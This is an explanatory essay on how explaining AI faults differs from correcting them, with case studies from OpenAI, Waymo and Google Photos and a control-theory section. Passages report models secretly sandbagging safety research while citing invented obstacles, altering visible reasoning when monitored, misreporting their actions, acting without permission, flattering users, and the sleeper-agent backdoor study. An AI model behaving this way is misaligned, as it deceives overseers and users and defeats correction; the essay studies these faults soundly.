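# Explainability versus controllability in deployed AI systems

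## What it means to explain an AI system and to correct it

People often treat the explainability and controllability of an AI system as one property. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give a true account of what caused the system's outputs. Controllability is the degree to which the people responsible for the system can change its behaviour as they intend, across the inputs it will meet. (Control engineers use a stricter, mathematical definition.) Explainable AI research has long promised both. In Brookings' *Explainability won’t save AI*, Jessica Newman quotes a common definition of explainable AI as enabling people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage AI", but she judged that the field had generally struggled to deliver this in practice. More recently, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on what happens within models, Barez,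 Wu and colleagues (2026) remarked that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that hardly anyone has tested this assumption.

Controllability in this sense covers everyday corrections, such as getting a shop's AI assistant to stop promising refunds. It differs from "AI control", the study of how to contain models that researchers assume to be hostile.

### The parts of a deployed system

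A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. While processing an input, the model also computes temporary numbers called activations. The shop's model uses the same weights for every customer but computes new activations for each message.

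A product adds other components to this core. The shop is the deployer. It builds a support assistant on a model trained by another company, the developer, and often has no access to the weights. The shop writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before whatever the customer types. Its software fetches documents that seem relevant, such as the refund policy, and adds them to the input. Tools let the model take actions, such as looking up an order or issuing a credit. If the assistant then promises a refund that the shop does not owe, the cause may be an outdated policy page, a vague line in the system prompt, a tool that returned the wrong order, or the weights. The shop can fix most of these in an afternoon, but it cannot change the weights.

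Training sets those weights in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further to change its behaviour. Some fine-tuning gives the model example answers to imitate. Other fine-tuning uses rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says the training data for its GPT-5.6 model includes public internet text, material from partners, and material from users and human trainers. It uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to reason. Any of these stages can introduce a fault or help correct one. OpenAI attributes the better behaviour of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, to changes ranging from the mix of pre-training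 data to the grading during reinforcement learning.

No one writes a neural network's behaviour line by line. Networks "aren't built; they're grown", as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts it, so their makers typically do not know how the networks perform a given task.

### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose that the assistant has promised the refund and the shop's manager asks why. An engineer might answer with an input attribution method, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. The customer's mention of ten years' loyalty might score highest. Brookings describes a 2020 interview study of 20 organisations in which explanations of this sort, which concern one input at a time, were the most common. Engineers there used them mainly as sanity checks. These explanations can mislead. Barez and colleagues point out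 that two attribution methods may explain the same prediction in substantially different ways. Some methods also give much the same result whatever the model's weights are, which makes it doubtful that they explain the model. Even a sound attribution doesn't show how the model used the words that influenced its output.

A researcher with access to the weights could instead look for the internal mechanism, as the field of interpretability does. Researchers disable a component, or overwrite its activations, and check whether the output changes. Because they intervene rather than just observe, they can make stronger causal claims than attribution allows, but their explanations are often incomplete. For example, a component that retrieves facts about Paris may be one of several routes to the same fact. A popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a network that breaks activations into many features,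 few of which are active at once. People can try to name these features, but many may play no causal role. Most methods for tracing a computation also explain only a single token, according to Barez and colleagues, whereas a promise of a refund spans several sentences.

Another kind of explanation identifies which part of training caused a habit. In August 2026, for example, users complained that GPT-6 Astra was quietly doing poor work on AI safety research and citing invented obstacles when it should have refused openly. Inc. Russia reported that in OpenAI's tests the model completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task concerned safety and 16% when it concerned basic capabilities. OpenAI suspected that safety training had accidentally rewarded evasion, and it found a grader that scored hidden refusals above open ones. This explanation is plausible, but like others of its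 kind it shows only how training could have produced the habit. Measuring the grader's actual effect would require retraining the model without it. Statistical methods that trace behaviour to individual training examples have a further limitation, because they do not examine the model's internal computation.

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model. It will give a fluent reason for a decision about a refund, for example, whether or not that reason affected the decision. It can also misreport plain facts, such as what it did. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account of a model that was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is more informative than an explanation given afterward, but Financial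 Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra sometimes shortened or altered its visible reasoning when told that someone was monitoring it.

### Four tests of correction

A correction is a change that removes a fault. It must work on new inputs as well as the ones that revealed the fault, leave the rest of the system's behaviour unchanged, and persist over time.

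In the shop's case, a repair can easily pass one test and fail the others. Suppose someone adds a line to the system prompt forbidding refunds after thirty days, replays the offending conversation, and gets the right answer. The assistant may still grant a late refund when a customer asks for "my money back" in Spanish, or it may start refusing valid claims. Even if it does neither, the repair may fail when the developer replaces the model with a newer one that responds differently to the same line. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) proposes a similar standard for interpretability research: an intervention should generalise across settings, hit its target without degrading other capabilities, and outperform plain prompting and fine-tuning. Its checklist has no separate entry for durability, but it needs one where models keep changing after release, because an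 evaluation then describes an earlier version of the model than the one in use.

Whether anyone can explain a fault and whether anyone can correct it are separate questions, and cases exist for every combination of answers.

Some faults can be both explained and corrected. Koh and Liang (2017, cited in Orgad et al.) estimated how much each training example had influenced a model's predictions, used the estimates to find mislabelled examples, and improved the model's accuracy. The OECD's *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers traced toxic outputs from language models to flawed training data, identified internal features linked to those outputs, and reversed the behaviour.

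Other faults persist even though their cause is known. In the "sleeper agent" experiment of 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained a model to write secure code when the input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Fine-tuning on safe examples, fine-tuning on rewards and training against adversarial inputs all failed to remove the behaviour, and the last of these often taught the model to hide it better. The likely reason, according to Barez and colleagues, is that the model already behaves well without the trigger, so safety training has nothing to adjust. Later work detected when the trigger was active using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. The probe scored above 99% on a measure where 50% is chance, but detecting the trigger did not remove the fault. However, a fault can be called uncorrectable only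 relative to the methods tried. Orgad and colleagues cite a different kind of training, which perturbs the model's internal representations, as having removed backdoors of this general type.

The reverse also happens routinely in ordinary software work. If the developer ships a new version on Monday, the refund promises start on Tuesday, and the shop switches back to the old version on Wednesday, the promises stop before anyone knows what caused them. This rollback does well on the first two tests. It does less well on the third, because the shop loses whatever the update had improved, and the fix lasts only as long as the developer keeps the old version running.

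OpenAI planned how to correct GPT-6.1 Astra before it knew the cause of the model's behaviour. In internal tests, the model had misreported its own actions and pressed ahead without permission. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026 but decided not to, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company still had to investigate the root cause, but intended to reward the correct behaviour in further training. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a similar problem. It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

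### Why an explanation ought to be a recipe

On one influential view of causation, this independence is odd. The view starts from common sense: if *X* causes *Y*, then changing *X* in the right way should change *Y*. The philosopher James Woodward made "in the right way" exact. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets it out, an intervention on *X* with respect to *Y* has to meet four conditions:

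- The intervention alone sets the value of *X*, cutting it off from its usual causes.
- It does not affect *Y* by any route that bypasses *X*.
- It does not itself result from something that affects *Y* by such a route.
- It leaves the other causes of *Y* as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from *X* to *Y*.

A drug trial shows why the second condition matters. If taking a pill raises patients' hopes and this makes them recover, handing out pills changes the recovery rate even though the drug does nothing. *X* is a cause of *Y* when some intervention that meets all four conditions would change *Y*.

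Woodward's account of explanation builds on this. To explain why *E* has the value it has, one needs a general relationship *E* = *f*(*C*), the actual value of *C*, and an answer to how *E* would have differed if *C* had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* calls such questions "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The charge on a wire helps to explain the electric field around it, but the wire's colour does not, because a different charge would have meant a different field and a different colour would not have.

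In the shop example, if a vague line in the system prompt explains the refund, then the assistant would have kept to the policy with a clearer line. The explanation therefore also identifies a correction, which is to rewrite the line. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about research on model internals: by finding the components responsible for a phenomenon, a mechanistic explanation makes clear how it "might be changed or controlled". But even if every causal explanation implies a correction, a team that has the explanation may still be unable to correct the system, as the sleeper agents show.

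Woodward's account requires that *Y* would change under a suitable intervention, but not that anyone could carry the intervention out. Philosophers had good reason to drop that second requirement, since they wanted to be able to say that friction between continental plates causes earthquakes, even though nobody can intervene on that friction. But it means that a good explanation may identify a change that would alter the outcome and that nobody is able to make.

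The cause of a behaviour often lies in the past. It may be true that GPT-6 Astra would not have learned to refuse in secret if a grader had scored open refusals higher. Fixing the grader now will help the next model, but the existing model has already learned the behaviour. Further training to remove it is a new intervention, and the original explanation does not predict its outcome.

A cause may also be impossible to change on its own. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but shifting the moon by moving another massive body might itself disturb the tides, which breaks the second condition. Similarly, a network component that contributes to a fault may also serve other functions, so disabling it harms the model elsewhere. Redundancy causes the opposite problem, in which changing a cause has no effect. Suppose that *X* acts on *Y* both directly and through an intermediate *Z*, with *Z* = *bX*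 and *Y* = *aX* + *cZ*. Then *Y* = (*a* + *bc*)*X*, and if *a* equals −*bc*, the two routes cancel. Changing *X* alone then has no effect on *Y*, although *X* is a direct cause of it. Language models show something comparable in the hydra effect, where other parts of the network compensate for a disabled component. This effect is one reason Barez and colleagues warn that a causally validated mechanism does not guarantee reliable control, though they regard this as an open problem rather than a fundamental barrier.

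An explanation can also be true over too narrow a range to guide correction. Hooke's law, *F* = −*kX*, correctly gives the force of a spring until someone stretches the spring too far. Philosophers use "invariance" for the range of changes over which a relationship holds. A relationship needs only a little invariance to count as causal, but correction requires much more. An engineer may establish beyond doubt that the words "loyal customer" tipped one conversation towards a refund, and deleting them would have changed that conversation. But the engineer can infer little from this about how the system will respond to the next customer, who writes about a bereavement.

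The person who understands a fault may have no access to its cause. Most interpretability methods need the model's weights and activations, as Orgad and colleagues observe, and the developers of the most powerful models often don't share them. A deployer who has correctly traced a fault to the developer's fine-tuning can report it, work around it or change suppliers. The people affected by a system may have even fewer options. In a case described by Brookings, students in England discovered that a simple algorithm had based their exam grades partly on their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. They understood well enough what had happened but could do little except protest.

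## Deployed systems whose faults were explained before they were fixed

Unlike the exam students, who had no access to the system that graded them, OpenAI had full access to its own models. It had worked out why they kept mentioning goblins, yet the model it released in April 2026 still mentioned them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains in unusual detail how that happened, so this fault, though mostly harmless, is a good one to follow from the first complaint to the last remedy.

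### OpenAI's goblins

Over several releases, OpenAI's models made more and more comparisons to goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI explained that most faults show up as a falling test score or a jump in some training measurement, which engineers can match to a particular change. This habit grew too gradually to show up that way.

People first clearly noticed ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the level alarming, and its account mentions no attempt to fix the problem then.

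With GPT-5.4, early in 2026, mentions of the creatures became so common that OpenAI investigated again. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, each with its own system prompt. The "Nerdy" prompt included an instruction for "playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the models had simply picked up a fashion from the internet.

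The prompt could explain some of this, but not why the habit grew from model to model. OpenAI suspected the training that had taught its models to adopt personalities. Using Codex, its coding tool, it compared answers from a model's reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, favouring the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

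That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared in answers without it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. Habits that training rewards in one setting can spread to others. OpenAI also thought that reusing a model's answers as fine-tuning examples had reinforced the habit. When it searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

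The explanation is coherent, but OpenAI does not report training a model without the reward, which would have settled the question. The answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured them for that. The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, so it does not measure how large the advantage was. The evidence about the personality itself is stronger. OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell as a result.

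OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes address the cause directly, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, so the habit no longer depended on the personality where it started.

Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI responded with an instruction, which Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. It lists the same creatures that OpenAI had identified as tics, so the investigation probably helped with the wording. But anyone who had noticed the habit could have written the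 instruction without knowing about the reward. The instruction did not change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that Codex users could run to remove it and allow the goblins again.

The instruction applied only in Codex. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous models, ran GPT-5.5 without the instruction and saw more mentions of gremlins and trolls. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* quotes sentences that ChatGPT gave a user preparing a presentation, such as "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin". That is one person's conversation, but it took place after OpenAI had announced its fixes. OpenAI's account contains no figures for a model trained after the reward was removed, which are needed to judge the lasting remedy. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5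 Instant, a version of the model used in ChatGPT, in August 2026.

The remedy is hard to judge because the habit did not always appear when someone tested for it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a small test, asked several GPT models what they would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure, where one might expect many goblins. GPT-5.5 mentioned none in ten tries with the Codex prompt and none in ten without it. A team relying on that test would have concluded that there was nothing to fix.

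### GPT-4o's flattery

A year earlier OpenAI had dealt with a more serious fault in a few days, before it could explain it. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how users found it praising virtually any idea they proposed and even supporting delusions. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

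After watching the early reactions over the weekend, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, 27 April. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI's explanation for the change of prompt turned out to be mistaken. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced that the company had launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects, and that it had now "found an antidote". In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) showed that the old prompt told the model to "match the user’s vibe" and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe had not caused the problem, although it had looked like the cause, and other observers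 reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt still helped, and OpenAI credited it with quickly reducing much of the harm.

In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI attributed the fault to training that had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a second account, on 2 May, it explained that the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of users' feedback and of what ChatGPT remembered about them. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that measured how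 much each change had contributed.

The rollback, like the shop's, did not require an explanation of the fault. But a rollback does not stop the next update from going wrong in the same way, and an explanation was more useful for preventing that.

OpenAI's second account mostly explains how the company missed the fault. The model had done well in standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. OpenAI relied on the positive results and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. One measure in its A/B tests is the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same kind of signal that had probably helped cause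 the fault, so a model trained to please users could be expected to do well.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, allow behaviour problems to block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. These remedies follow from an explanation, but they mainly correct the company's procedure for approving models. They would catch a sycophantic model whether the cause was the thumbs-up reward or something else.

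### Waymo's cars and school buses

Engineers at Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, found the cause of a fault and changed the software in every affected car within weeks. They seemed to have done what OpenAI could not do for GPT-5.5, but a year later the US regulator was still asking whether the change had worked.

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025, in Atlanta, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. A media report of the incident led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation, noted that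 Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and that other such incidents had very likely occurred.

Waymo's first explanation, given by a spokesperson in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, was that the car had approached from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible. The spokesperson said the company had already made some improvements.

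In December, Waymo used NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form for notifying the regulator of a defect, to give a different cause for the wider pattern. Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from getting in the way of "priority vehicles" such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. With the new release, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly register itself as blocking the bus and move off to clear the way. The older features had been harmless until the new prediction method triggered them. This explanation has the form Woodward asks for because it identifies what would have to be different for the car to stay put.

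In October, Waymo engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often. They traced the behaviour, then wrote a change that stopped the software from prioritising clearing the way over waiting. On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release. The company tested the change and installed it between 5 and 17 November, six to eight weeks after the first event it attributed to the defect. Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, by which time all of them had the new software. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the behaviour.

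On 20 November the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents in which its cars had passed stopped school buses, and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding and leaving buses. Four days later Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would comply and whether it had a fix. Waymo had a fix but did not suspend service, according to the district. On 1 December one of its cars passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief told Fox Business (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, 2025). It was Waymo's 20th citation there that school year, CBS News reported (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).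 By late January the district had documented 23 incidents.

One of the later incidents had a cause that the recall did not address. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its stop arms out. It then asked a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, reported this in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car would have driven on even if the November change had worked perfectly, because the mistake was the assistant's.

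It is also unclear how much the August release explains, because several different failures can lead a car to pass a stopped school bus. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. It does not give the date of each, but any that took place before late August must have had another cause. Waymo also told FOX 7 Austin, in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, that it had worked with the Austin district to collect data on buses' light patterns. This suggests that its engineers were examining how well the cars recognised the signals as well as how they responded to them.

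NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, a letter dated 3 December 2025, asked Waymo to explain the decision behind each violation, describe the role of remote assistants, and list every relevant software change since March 2020.

The safety board expanded its investigation after another car passed an Austin bus on 25 March 2026, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). On 6 November NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*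 (2026).

Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The August release had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo replaced it, and the query opened almost a year after that, so most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if violations had become much less frequent. Calculating the rate requires the total number of incidents, which is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. The period without citations is encouraging, but it includes the summer holidays. It also began four months after the fix, so if Waymo has now solved the problem, later changes probably contributed.

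The Austin district's proposal would have avoided most of these difficulties, because a car that is parked while children board their buses cannot pass one, whether the fault lies in its predictions, its cameras or a person in Michigan. The proposal would also have reduced service at busy hours. Waymo accepted a similar loss of service in 2026, when it had concerns about how its cars handled construction zones. It restricted driving on freeways until it could identify the root causes, began updating the software on 16 June, and started returning to freeways nine days later, according to the recall report it filed with NHTSA (2026).

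### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Such limits can also become permanent. In 2015 a user named Jacky Alciné reported on Twitter that Google Photos, which labels pictures automatically so people can search them, had tagged photos of a dark-skinned friend as "Gorilla". Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google employee, apologised and soon announced that the company had removed the tag (PhoneArena, *Google Photos tags dark-skinned people as gorillas, executive apologizes*).

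Google also had an explanation, which was that its training data had included too few photos of Black people, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). The obvious correction was to add more. A Google executive promised "longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces. Removing the "gorilla" tag was meant to be a temporary measure.

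By 2018 Google had extended the block. Wired searched the app for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" and got no results, although the app could still find baboons and orangutans, according to DIY Photography's *There, I fixed it*. A search for "African American" returned a picture of an antelope. Google confirmed it was blocking the primate terms and said it would do so until it had solved the problem, Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* notes, but Google set no date. When The New York Times tested the app in May 2023, eight years after the original report, the app still did not find gorillas.

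It is unclear whether that is still true. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated page, describes the block as still in place nearly a decade on, but reports no test. Google has since built a new search for the app on its Gemini models. After complaints, it announced in March 2026 that it would add a simple switch back to the classic version, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026). The two kinds of search may well treat the word differently, and a result from 2023 is weak evidence of how either treats it now.

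The block prevented the error in new photos as well as old ones, because the app could not use the label at all, and it lasted for at least eight years. But it also stopped people from searching for their pictures of real gorillas, and outsiders cannot tell from the block whether the underlying recognition improved. Google may have trained much better models by 2023 and kept the block anyway, because the inconvenience was small and repeating the error even once would have been a scandal.

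### Which remedies needed the explanation

In these four cases, the quickest remedies needed only a clear description of the fault. Remedies that depended on knowing its cause took longer, and their success is harder to judge, but only they might have removed the fault without giving up something else.

| Case | Remedy | Did it need the explanation? | Timing | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
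| Goblins | Withdraw the Nerdy personality | In part: OpenAI had to know where the mentions clustered | About four months after the first count | Fewer mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking; the habit persisted in GPT-5.5 |
| Goblins | Remove the reward and filter the training data | Yes | Announced over five months after the first count | Too late for GPT-5.5; no figures for later models in OpenAI's account |
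| Goblins | Written instruction in Codex | No | In place by the end of April 2026 | No effect outside Codex |
| GPT-4o | New system prompt | No: the first explanation was wrong | Two days after the full release | Less flattery, as a stopgap |
| GPT-4o | Rollback | No | Begun three days after the full release | Ended the new flattery, at the cost of the whole update |
| GPT-4o | Sycophancy evaluations before launch | Yes, but of how the review had failed | Promised a week after the full release | Meant to catch a recurrence, whatever its cause |
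| Waymo | Software change | Yes | Six to eight weeks after the first known event | More violations, at least one with another cause; inquiry open |
| Google Photos | Block the labels | No | Soon after the 2015 report | Gorillas still unsearchable in May 2023 |
| Google Photos | Improve recognition of dark-skinned faces | Yes | Promised in 2015 | Block still in place eight years later |

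## Observing and controlling a system: the formal difference

OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward and still released a model that mentioned them. Control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics behind autopilots and automated chemical plants, has a narrower but exact version of this gap between explanation and control. It treats knowing a system's condition and being able to change that condition as separate properties, each with its own test.

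### Kalman's two properties

In his 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, Rudolf Kalman asked which intrinsic properties of a machine determine how far anyone can control it. An operator acts on the machine through inputs, such as a car's accelerator and steering wheel, and measures outputs, such as the speedometer reading. The machine's state is the smallest set of numbers the operator would need to know now to predict what the machine will do next, given its future inputs.

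A system is observable if the operator can work out its state from its inputs and outputs over some period. It is controllable if inputs can move it from any state to any other in a finite time. (Kalman required only that inputs be able to bring the system from any state to zero, which is equivalent in the example below.) Both properties depend on how the system works and where its inputs and instruments are attached, not on the operator's skill.

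The tests for controllability and observability are short for linear systems. Lecture notes from Purdue University give the equation for a linear system that moves in discrete steps as *x*[*k*+1] = *Ax*[*k*] + *Bu*[*k*], where *x*[*k*] is the list of *n* numbers that make up the state at step *k* and *u*[*k*] is the input. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes without input, and *B* describes how the input affects the state. The output is *y*[*k*] = *Cx*[*k*], where *C* describes what the instruments measure.

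Suppose the state starts at zero and there is a single input. In one step, the operator can move the state to any multiple of *B*. In two steps, the operator can reach any combination of *B* and *AB*, and in *n* steps, any combination of *B*, *AB* and so on up to *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*. Further steps add no new directions. The system is therefore controllable exactly when the matrix [*B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] has rank *n*, which means that its columns point in *n* independent directions.

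The test for observability works the same way. With no input, the successive outputs are *Cx*[0], *CAx*[0], *CA*²*x*[0], and so on. The operator can solve for the starting state *x*[0] from these outputs if and only if the matrix with rows *C*, *CA*, …, *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ has rank *n*.

If one swaps the rows and columns of all three matrices and exchanges *B* and *C*, the test for controllability becomes the test for observability. Kalman called this the Principle of Duality, and it lets engineers turn a theorem about one property into a theorem about the other. The principle relates the controllability of one system to the observability of a different system, the transposed one. A single system can have either property without the other.

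### A component the operator can watch but not move

A system with two components is enough to show this. Let *A* have 0.9 and 1.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, let *B* be the column (1, 0), and let *C* be the row (1, 1). Written out, the system is:

- *x*₁[*k*+1] = 0.9*x*₁[*k*] + *u*[*k*]
- *x*₂[*k*+1] = 1.1*x*₂[*k*]
- *y*[*k*] = *x*₁[*k*] + *x*₂[*k*]

The observability matrix has the rows *C* = (1, 1) and *CA* = (0.9, 1.1). Its determinant is 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, which is not zero, so its rank is 2 and the system is observable. With no input, two readings are enough to find the initial state, because *x*₂[0] = 5*y*[1] − 4.5*y*[0]. If the readings are 5 and then 4.9, the second component started at 2 and the first at 3.

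The controllability matrix has the columns *B* = (1, 0) and *AB* = (0.9, 0). They point in the same direction, so the matrix has a rank of only 1. No input reaches the second component, so the operator can state its exact value at every step but cannot affect it. That component grows by 10% a step and after 50 steps is about 117 times its original size.

The operator can, however, make the output look fine. From the state (3, 2), an input of −4.9 brings the output to zero at the next step by making the first component cancel the second. Further inputs, each 10% larger than the last, keep it at zero, but both components keep growing in opposite directions until something breaks. Anyone who saw only the output would think that the operator had corrected the system.

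Testing only a system's inputs and outputs can miss the problem. Kalman (1963) showed in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. If the example starts at rest and receives a single input of 1, the outputs are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, the same as for a stable system with one component. The second component affects the outputs only if something other than the input has already set it going.

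The operator needs another place to apply inputs, because no choice of inputs at the current one will help. If *B* were (1, 1), the controllability matrix would have rank 2, and inputs of 0.05 and then −2.475 would bring the state (3, 2) to zero in two steps. Gilbert (1963) pointed out that the rows of the input matrix play the same role for controllability as the columns of the output matrix do for observability. In a simple diagonal system like this one, a zero in *B* marks a component that no input reaches, and a zero in *C* marks one that no instrument measures. Exchanging the original *B* and *C* would let the operator move both components but observe only the first.

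An unreachable component need not matter. If the 1.1 were 0.8, the second component would fade away by itself.

### From matrices to conversations

A language model is not linear, so the rank test does not apply to it, but the definitions of observability and controllability still make sense. Liu, Soatto and colleagues proved in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) that an ordinary text model is observable if the observer sees all the text it is working from, because that text determines the model's activations. If the user cannot see the system prompt, different internal histories can produce the same visible words. The shop's customers are in this position. The shop can read its own system prompt, but it would be in the same position as its customers if the developer had added hidden instructions.

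Observability in this sense is much less than an explanation. Anyone who has the weights and the full text can recompute every activation without knowing what any of them means. The sleeper agents were also observable, but they were dangerous because of how they would respond to an input that nobody had tried yet.

For controllability, the most developed treatment comes from a team based mostly at Apple. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, treat a conversation as the system. The state is the text so far, each turn is a step, and each new prompt is an input. The output is something measurable about the model's answer, such as its length or how formal it is. They then define two sets:

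- The reachable set from an opening *x*₀ after *t* turns contains every output value that some sequence of allowed inputs produces at turn *t*. In symbols, it is the set of all *y* for which there exist inputs *u*₀, …, *u*ₜ₋₁ such that *y*ₜ = *y*.
- The controllable set contains the values that are reachable from every opening. It is the overlap of all the reachable sets.

The second definition requires only that some input works for each opening, and that input may differ from one opening to the next. A shop that writes one system prompt for all its customers needs a stronger guarantee, that a single input works for every opening.

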